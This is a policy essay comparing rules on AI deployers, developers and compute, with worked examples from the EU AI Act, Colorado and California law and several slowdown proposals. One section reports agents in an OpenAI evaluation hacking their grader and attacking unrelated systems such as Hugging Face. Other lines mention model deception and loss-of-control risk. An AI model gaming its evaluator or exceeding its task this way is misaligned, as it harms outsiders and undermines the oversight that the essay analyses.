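- put trained people with enough authority in charge of overseeing the system
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months
- stop using the system, and tell the provider and the regulator, if following the instructions may be dangerous
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them

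Employers must also inform their workers before using such a system in the workplace. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance have a further duty to assess, before using such a system, whom it might harm and what they would do about it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces this duty.

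### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose a German logistics company with 60 employees downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, trains it further on the company's past hiring decisions, and uses it to rank job applicants. The company probably thinks of itself as a deployer, since it doesn't sell software.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways for a deployer to become a provider under the Act: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A company can do the last by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) warns that using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, can be enough.

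The company can't avoid these duties by having a manager check the rankings. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 treat a system as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision, as Data Protection Report explains. A program that only extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can escape most of the duties, but one that ranks applicants can't. Using a free model doesn't remove the duties either, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

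| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| The Chinese developer, as provider of the model | Meet the separate rules for general-purpose models, and agree in writing what information and help the company will get |
| The company, as provider of the screening system | Manage its risks, document it, check that it meets the Act's requirements, register it, attach a CE mark and correct any faults |
| The company, as deployer | Oversee and monitor the system, use suitable data, keep logs, report serious incidents and tell applicants about it |

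The company is both provider and deployer, so it must write the instructions and also follow them. If it had bought a finished screening program and used it as intended, the vendor would have the duties in the second row and the company would have only those in the third.

The developer's duties will be the hardest to enforce. The Act requires a written agreement even when a general-purpose model is free, but people who download weights don't normally negotiate with anyone. If the developer had released a whole system rather than a model, it would have to give any company that repurposed the system technical documents, a warning about known failures and access for testing. However, the developer can avoid this by clearly specifying, perhaps in one sentence of its terms of use, that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That could leave a small company responsible for a system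 it doesn't fully understand.

### Later starting dates

None of the high-risk duties bind the company yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for hiring and other listed uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. In mid-2026 the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the Commission had also not yet issued its guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers.

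Systems already in use on the new starting date get a grace period that lasts as long as their design stays the same. Our logistics company could therefore start ranking applicants in November 2027 and continue without meeting the high-risk duties, though it would still have to obey discrimination and data protection law. This gives the company a reason to keep an old model even when better ones come out every few months, because switching might count as a significant change.

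### Colorado starts again

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, businesses criticised its requirements for risk management and impact assessments. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and relies more on disclosure and consumers' rights.

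The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential government services. If our logistics company were in Denver, it would have to tell applicants that it used such technology. A rejected applicant would get a plain-language account of the technology's role and could ask how to correct wrong personal data (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The applicant could also request a meaningful human review, according to the official summary (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

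California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but they are easier for an employer to avoid:

| | EU | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk or equivalent rules start | December 2, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Can human review exempt a ranking tool? | No | Not if the ranking still materially influences the decision | Yes, if the reviewer understands the output, weighs other relevant information and can change the decision |
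| Are small companies covered? | Yes | Yes, and nonprofits too | Mostly not, if revenue is below about $28 million and they handle little personal data |

Suppose a large Californian employer gets 20,000 applications a year. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. The employer may be tempted to have someone approve the AI's rankings without properly reading the applications, and a regulator would struggle to tell from the paperwork that this had happened.

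Colorado's attorney general enforces the state's new law. Until 2030, the office must give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation before taking action. The law doesn't give rejected applicants a new right to sue, though they can still sue under existing discrimination law.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks that businesses get at least twelve months to adapt after the rules are final. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding. He also complains that the state hasn't estimated what compliance will cost. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules.

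The main duties in these laws haven't taken effect, so nobody can yet measure how well companies comply with them or whether they help anyone. An older New York City law is a discouraging precedent. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Many of the others may not have used a tool the law covers, but outsiders couldn't tell, and a rule on the use of AI is hard to enforce without knowing who uses it.

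### Regulators, courts, insurers and public buyers

Governments can also regulate deployers without a general AI law. Bank supervisors already examine how banks make loans, and they can do the same when a model does part of the work. The EU partly relies on this supervision, letting banks meet their duty to monitor high-risk AI systems by following existing financial rules. Professional licensing works similarly. A doctor who follows bad advice from an AI system still answers to a medical board, which can judge the treatment without knowing how the model works.

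Liability gives deployers a reason to be careful even when no regulator is watching. Colorado's new law divides fault between developers and deployers when someone proves unlawful discrimination. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability that arises solely from its own actions, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. If a court awarded a job applicant $100,000 and found the developer 40% at fault, the developer would owe $40,000 and the employer that deployed the system would owe $60,000. But if the developer were in China and had no American assets, the applicant might never collect the $40,000.

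An employer could buy insurance against such claims, and the insurer could offer a lower price to employers that test their tools. But to set a sensible price, the insurer needs to estimate how often claims will occur. If the chance of a $5 million claim in a given year could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected cost ranges from $500 to $50,000. Insurers have decades of data on car crashes but far less on AI hiring tools, so at first they may refuse coverage or charge every employer a high price.

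Governments also deploy AI and can set conditions on what they buy and use. In the EU, public authorities will not be allowed to use high-risk systems missing from the official register. If the government is a big enough customer, such conditions can change a supplier's behaviour without binding the rest of the economy. Governments can also use them for other purposes, as when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

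### Naming Chinese models

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule that would require American companies to name on their websites any Chinese AI models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by AsiaOne. The aim was to make companies less reliant on Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would ever become a formal rule.

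It would affect Airbnb, for example, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses mostly American models and runs the few Chinese ones only through American providers, with its data kept separate. DoorDash sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi. A US government website has also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

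The proposal shows how a government can act against foreign models by regulating the companies that deploy them. The US government can't make Alibaba stop publishing Qwen, but it can require Airbnb to disclose that it uses the model. Some customers might then complain, and Airbnb might switch. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, called disclosure an important step in managing the risks of Chinese open-weight models. He thinks those risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

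But a model's nationality is a poor guide to customers' risk. An employer could use an American model to reject applicants unfairly, while a Chinese model might only sort customers' questions by topic. It can also be unclear whether a model still counts as Chinese. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi. Reuters' parent company uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained". Exempting such models would let companies avoid the rule with some extra training, but including them would mean labelling models whose behaviour has changed a lot since they left China.

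### The case for regulating use

Both a16z and Koonin would rather regulate the use of AI than its development. The spread of AI makes their arguments stronger than they would be if three American companies controlled every capable model.

An argument about whom to regulate can be right even when it suits the business of those making it. As an investor in technology companies, a16z would benefit from lighter rules on developers. Leading developers might benefit from rules on development that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Deployers have interests too. Business opposition helped to get rid of Colorado's first law, and the Chamber of Commerce is now trying to soften the second. Support in principle for regulating use may therefore shrink once the rules specify what a shop or clinic has to do.

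One good reason to regulate deployers is that they are usually in the regulator's jurisdiction. Colorado can't inspect Moonshot's training runs in China, but it can question an employer in Denver, look at its records and take it to court. The employer has an office and customers in the state, and probably wants to stay in business. Regulating deployers works less well for users who ignore the law.

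The people a government can reach often can't inspect the model. Open-weight releases usually leave out details of the training data, and users of a closed model can't see the weights. The chain of suppliers can also be long, as when a company builds a product with Cursor, whose model comes partly from Moonshot. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the AI Act.

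Deployers can still find some problems by testing results. Our logistics company could run 1,000 old applications through its program, half from men and half from women with similar qualifications. If the program shortlisted 150 men and 75 women, the company would know that something was wrong without examining the model's weights.

Rare faults are harder for a company to detect. Suppose a fault affects one application in 5,000 and the company gets 500 applications a year. It has only about a 10% chance of encountering the fault in any year, and it probably wouldn't recognise the fault from a single case. A thousand such companies would together have about 100 cases a year, but only a developer or regulator that collected their reports would be likely to notice the pattern.

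### Who can fix a problem most cheaply

Another argument for rules on use is that the same model can be harmless in one job and harmful in another. Under the EU's draft guidelines, for example, a logistics company's system would not be high-risk if it assigned tasks by workers' availability or location, but it would be if it allocated delivery slots by workers' reliability scores. Both systems could use the same model, so nobody could learn from testing the model before release which system the company was going to build.

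Other faults appear wherever the model is used. If the developer could fix one for €500,000, but 10,000 deployers each spend €2,000 working around it instead, they spend €20 million in total. Many of them might do the work badly or not at all. For such faults, a rule on the developer is cheaper and probably more effective. With an open-weight model, though, deployers still have to install the corrected version themselves.

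The EU combined both approaches in a ban that started on December 2, 2026. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. Deployers may not use AI to make such material. Providers may not release systems intended to make it, or systems that are likely to make it and lack reasonable safeguards.

Rules on use also remain workable as the number of models grows. A ban on discriminatory hiring can stay the same whether employers choose among ten models or ten thousand. Labour regulators already have authority over employers, so they can start work without a complete list of models.

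But as AI spreads, so does the number of deployers, and many of them are small. Suppose it costs €100,000 to meet the duties of a provider. A company that hires 10,000 people a year would pay €10 per hire, while our logistics company would pay €5,000 per hire if it hires 20. A small company could reasonably decide to ignore the rules and hope not to be caught.

The EU has already eased one duty for this reason. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July they have only had to take measures to support their staff's learning, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. According to the amending regulation, the stricter duty burdened smaller companies in particular. The change may be sensible, but it also gives people less protection from deployers who don't understand their systems.

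Small companies could avoid most of the cost by buying a finished product from a vendor that has already done the compliance work. Data Protection Report advises deployers to set up policies and technical controls so that they don't become providers by accident. This is good advice for a small employer, but if many companies follow it, fewer will adapt open-weight models themselves and large vendors will gain customers. Heavy rules on use could therefore concentrate the market, much as critics fear rules on models would.

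### Adding to rules on models

Some researchers think governments need rules at several levels. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that testing a model before release is becoming less informative, because people can make it more capable afterwards. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

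People can improve a released model by letting it use more computation on each task. With a method for combining many attempts, a Qwen model with about 4 billion weights performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. People can also connect a model to tools. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. A government might also give a model secret data on weapons or pathogens that its developer never had.

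Goemans and colleagues want to add four kinds of rules to those on models:

- The builder of a system, such as a coding assistant, could have to test it if it is much more capable than the model underneath.
- A company could have to set up safety staff, internal reporting channels and clear lines of responsibility.
- An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, could have limits on what it may access and an identity that others can trace.
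- A cloud provider could have to check who its customers are and look for suspicious patterns in their use of chips.

Each of these has problems. Most systems add little to the model's abilities, and regulators would have trouble finding the few that add more. The tests for agents need work, since agents that behave well alone may collude or get in each other's way when together. Cloud providers would have to respect their customers' privacy, and a hacker's heavy use of chips may not stand out from other customers' use. Goemans and colleagues admit that nobody has studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is practical or legal.

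Their argument supports rules on use, because a developer can't foresee everything people will do with its model. It doesn't support giving up rules on developers. Many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model still matters a lot. Google would benefit if other companies took over some of the responsibility for safety, but it also sells cloud computing and would have to pay for some of the monitoring.

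### Regulating large developers as companies

In the 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose company-level rules, or entity-based regulation. The rules would apply to a developer based on traits of the company, such as its spending on AI research, rather than because one of its models passed a threshold. Regulators could then examine the company's security, testing and decision-making.

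A threshold based on company spending would avoid this problem with a training threshold of 10^26 operations, which would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. A company that spends as much on computing as Anthropic would find it much harder to stay below a spending threshold. Company-level rules could also cover models that nobody outside the company has used. Frontier models still in development carried out cyberattacks in the summer of 2026, and a rule that took effect only at release, or only when an outside deployer was involved, would have come too late.

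Goemans and colleagues support rules on organisations as a foundation but doubt they would be enough. Companies might fill in forms without becoming safer, and licences could protect established developers from new competitors. Such rules also do little about open-weight models, whose use is spread among many organisations. The US government could supervise OpenAI closely and still have no power to inspect Moonshot. A spending threshold would miss a small developer that reached the same level of capability two years later for a hundredth of the cost.

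## Which dangers each approach can reach

How much it matters that a rule misses such a developer depends on the danger. It hardly matters for unfair hiring, because regulators can still reach the employers. With a man-made epidemic, a small company that publishes a dangerous model does as much harm as a large one, even if it publishes two years later. If the danger is that the world's most capable AI system escapes human control, a company two years behind the frontier probably isn't the main concern. So regulating deployers instead of models could work well against some dangers and hardly at all against others.

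### Unfair decisions and unsafe products

Lawful organisations can do a lot of harm with AI without meaning to. A bank may refuse loans unfairly, or a hospital may trust a faulty diagnosis. Regulators can easily find and fine such organisations, and the duties that the EU and Colorado have written for deployers depend on this.

Containment would hardly help prevent discrimination. A bank, for example, doesn't need a frontier model to discriminate, since it can do so with a simple scoring formula. As AI spreads, regulators have more deployers to watch but can keep applying the same laws.

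Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to emphasise the use of AI over its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. They also doubt that countries will compete to have the laxest rules, because a country that lets its hospitals use unsafe AI mostly hurts its own patients. They compare this with nuclear technology, where countries raced to build weapons but not power stations, because power station accidents happen close to home and fear of them turned the public in many countries against the industry.

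Rules on use work less well when nobody can trace the harm to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, people can usually blame the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms do. Harm from some uses of AI will probably also be hard to trace. If forty employers use the same faulty screening program, an applicant rejected by all forty may think she was just unlucky.

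Lawmakers can also make such rules too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against classifying whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk, because one program in a field may make important decisions while another only reads scanned forms. The EU's exemption for programs that only extract information from CVs partly addresses this objection.

### Attackers who ignore the law

Someone who wants to release a pathogen already plans to commit mass murder, so a rule about AI use adds little to the punishment he risks, and he may expect to die in the attack anyway. Liability wouldn't deter him either, because he couldn't pay compensation for a million deaths.

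Even a law that deterred nearly everyone could fail to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 people are able and somewhat inclined to commit a crime, and the threat of prison stops 990 of them. That would be a success against fraud, but if the crime is releasing an engineered virus, the other ten could each kill millions.

The spread of AI makes this danger worse by giving more people the means to cause harm. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan is especially worried about biology. He thinks AI tools without good safeguards could guide a non-expert through getting the materials and making a pathogen, and might also help them disperse it, which is otherwise a bottleneck.

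Developers can train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a brittle defence, because the purpose of a request often isn't clear from its wording. A fraudster can ask for a persuasive email in the same words as a marketing department. They would put the main defences "downstream" of the model, such as filters that catch the email when it arrives. Their argument is weaker in biology, where few people with legitimate aims need help making a virus more contagious, so refusing such requests does little harm. But refusal training doesn't stop someone who has downloaded the model and removed its safeguards.

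### Suppliers that an attacker still needs

An attacker who ignores the law may still have to buy something from a company that obeys it, so a rule on that company can stop him.

DNA synthesis companies are probably the best example. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. If something matches, an expert reviews the order before the company ships it. The screening is the same whether the customer got his instructions from Kimi, Claude or a textbook. He still needs the DNA even if AI gets cheaper, though AI might help him disguise a dangerous sequence as a harmless one.

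Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening these orders better, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps in the defences. Michael O'Hanlon, who replies to Chan in the same Brookings collection, calls screening people who seek advanced synthesis tools promising. He is less hopeful about arms control, because laboratories and computers don't have the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear work easier to spot, and countries have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

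Screening DNA orders fails if one supplier doesn't do it, because an attacker only has to find that supplier. He might also split his order among companies that can't see each other's records, or buy a machine to make short pieces of DNA in his own laboratory.

The US government has been slow to close these gaps. Many large DNA suppliers screen orders voluntarily. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not require companies to screen orders from customers who paid privately, as a terrorist would. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A law requiring every seller to screen would be a small burden compared with licensing AI models, since far fewer companies sell DNA than build or use AI.

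Cloud companies are a weaker chokepoint, because an attacker needs only a dozen or so chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and renting that many is ordinary. Attackers may not need a cloud company for long, since models that fit on a home computer have tended to catch up with a given frontier model within about a year.

American rules don't yet do much to make hosts look for a criminal in Ohio who rents twelve chips from them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The chip rule of November 2026 mainly targets Chinese companies.

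Hackers need only a computer, a model and a target with a flaw, and nothing like a DNA order, so the lasting defence is to fix the flaw, ideally during the adaptation buffer. Kapoor and Narayanan find some comfort in the early internet, when for a while 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by making better browsers, testing their software automatically and paying people to report flaws, and governments didn't restrict computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk this time.

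In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say they think AI will almost certainly help people invent at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against. Even where defences eventually work, they expect a period of exposure first, which a delay could shorten. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that greatly exceeds human ability.

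A delay would work better if China and the United States cooperated. Chan suggests common safety guidelines, so that attackers can't pick whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI and to set up an emergency hotline. In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish an incident hotline with China, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

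### A system that its developer can't control

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 began during a test inside OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI agents acted on their own to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training its models.

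*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. The swarm hurt nobody and did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable one could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

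Few companies can build such systems, and governments know where to find them. Punishment would deter these companies from taking some risks, but it can't stop an honest mistake. Competition also gives each company a reason not to slow down alone.

Rules on deployers mostly miss this danger, because OpenAI's agents did their damage before any customer had used them. Common Dreams reports that two members of the House introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act in September, which would have a federal agency publish guidelines to help organisations deploy AI agents safely. The guidelines might help a developer that uses agents in its own research, but they would be voluntary.

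Narayanan and Kapoor consider the whole danger speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the question. They expect companies to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner asked for them "as quickly as possible", its makers would switch it off and redesign it. The Hugging Face attack counts against this expectation, because the agents harmed outsiders before anyone had trusted them with an important job. But the attack supports their point that ordinary computer security also protects people against AI that misbehaves.

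### Proposals to slow or halt the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

In his September essay, Amodei goes further and says that companies must slow down now. He once saw little point in this because, he writes, models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He writes that today's models, however, show in detail how AI can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

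Amodei proposes three steps, which needn't happen in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as some banks do with government supervisors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

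Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with such evaluators. In November, Amodei suggested a law that would also require risk assessments and audits, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a complete pause because he considers it infeasible and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

A speed limit requires something to measure. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan explains that a company would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit based on loss and still build a much more capable model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier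 labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

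The definitions in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* are very broad. The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Depending on how officials read "broad", the best models of late 2026 might already qualify. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the capacity to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models.

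Several employees of AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans then controlled. The same week, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Scher and colleagues have drafted the strictest of these plans, an agreement led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the agreement would ban new training runs on that scale.

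Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory and search for existing ones. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. A secret project running 16 of them at half that speed would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. The limit on chips would therefore make it hard to secretly break the limit on training.

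The agreement would also prohibit research that makes general AI systems more capable. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first and then, if necessary, sabotage or other measures to disrupt their work. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for this yet, so they suggest building up to it in stages. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the US government make a modest start by using its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

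### What the spread of AI does to these proposals

The spread of older capabilities doesn't defeat any of these plans, because they mainly concern systems more capable than today's. Amodei's speed limits could work without anyone recalling Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing models. The dozen or so H200 chips that can run Kimi calculate about as fast as H100s, so they would stay within the 16-chip limit. The agreement would therefore do little about a terrorist who already has a copy of Kimi.

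A slowdown fails if followers overtake the leaders. If only the United States paused, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another country's developers might catch up in a couple of years. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese companies as well, since they would have less capable American models to learn from. This is plausible if Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, but even if they slowed, they could still overtake American companies that had stopped.

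A more lasting problem is that training a given system takes less computation as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^26 operations to train with today's methods. MIRI's ban starts at 10^24, a hundredth of that. If better methods divide the operations needed by g each year, the system will fall below the ban's threshold after ln(100) / ln(g) years. It will take twice as long to fall below 10^22, where monitoring starts.

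| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until 10^24 operations are enough | Years until 10^22 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, while Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold. At the faster rate, it would take just over five years before a group with 16 chips could train the dangerous system in two weeks without needing permission. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and are certain it isn't desirable.

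Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research. If a ban cut the yearly improvement from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the agreement would last more than four times as long. But research is harder to monitor than chips, because a researcher can work on a new idea with just a notebook. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the right skills. One big discovery could still badly damage the plan. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, as much as around two years of ordinary progress.

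Amodei's plan would face a similar problem. Evaluators can work inside a handful of companies, but cheaper training will let more companies build systems as capable as the ones he fears. A slowdown could still be worthwhile if researchers learn to control such systems before more companies can build them.

### Who gets the power

All these proposals would give somebody more power over AI. Dave Karpf, who has spent years criticising technology executives' manifestos, doesn't want Amodei to have it. He agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If the leading companies agree on how fast everyone may develop AI, they may also protect their lead.

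Containment can concentrate power in more ordinary ways. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if only a few companies are allowed to offer capable models, thousands of products will depend on the same models, and a flaw in one will affect every product that uses it. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access to models that some safety research needs. And if the weights leaked anyway, a society that had relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences.

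Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They favour measures that help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better defences against known risks. They also cautiously support open models and competition. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so governments should be ready to change course. Measures that concentrate control of AI may help against a superintelligence but add to the danger from the people who control it, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise would solve this conflict.

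Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such numbers are only personal judgements, because there are no similar past events and no precise model to base them on. They are right that 10% isn't a measurement, but neither is 0.1%, so a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess.

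*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) describes how far permanent containment might have to go. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys civilisation. Such a technology might, for instance, let almost anyone kill millions. If even a few people wanted to use it, the authorities would have to stop every one of them in advance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose recordings are checked by software for suspicious behaviour. He isn't recommending this, and he recognises that such a system could help a tyrant. But if a model that can help make a pathogen can one day run on any laptop, keeping it from every attacker would take surveillance of roughly this kind.

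Governments have expanded surveillance in response to a new technology before. Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorism with dynamite contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance. They offer three signs that a government measure is extraordinary and needs a very good justification: it acts before the harm has happened, it restricts people who aren't causing the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The order that shut off Claude in June 2026 arguably had all three. The Sanders and Casar bill has the first two but not the third, because Congress would have to debate and pass it.

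Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the powers in their agreement, which include tracking researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. A company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. Their agreement would prevent this by making sure nobody has such a system.

People who would allow a few companies to hold a model can argue that five companies are easier to supervise than 100,000 strangers. Suppose each company has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with the model, so the total risk is about 5%. If 100,000 people hold copies instead, and each is 10,000 times less likely than a company to cause a catastrophe, the total is about 10%. But this comparison leaves out how others could respond. If many people have the model, some can use it for defence,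 whereas a single holder that abuses its power may have no rival able to stop it.

The argument also works only if the few holders have to answer to someone. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could at least disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions about risk. An inspector with legal powers who reported to elected politicians and was subject to the courts would be a stronger check.

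Open models protect people from a company or government that wants to cut off their access, but they don't make everyone equally powerful. A newspaper with a dozen chips can't match a government with several data centres, even if both run the same model.

Rules on use can restrain governments too, because governments also deploy AI. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, for example. But a government has to enforce such rules against itself, so they depend on independent courts and a free press. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, where the abuse of power could be especially dangerous.

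In the table below, preparation includes screening DNA orders, which doesn't require any control over AI.

| Danger | Containment | Preparation | Rules on deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm by lawful organisations | Little help, since old and simple models can cause it | Some help, such as training staff to spot mistakes | The best fit, if people can trace the harm |
| Deliberate mass harm | Delays attackers until someone publishes a capable model | The best lasting defence, through repaired software, protective equipment and DNA screening | Hardly deter attackers, though similar rules can bind their suppliers |
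| Loss of control over a frontier system | The best fit while few companies can train one, but weaker as training gets cheaper | Can limit the damage, but may fail against a much more capable system | Mostly too late, because the harm can start inside the developer |
| Concentration of power | Can make it worse, unless the holders answer to courts and voters | Helps if defences and expertise are widely shared | Can limit abuses by companies and officials where courts are independent |
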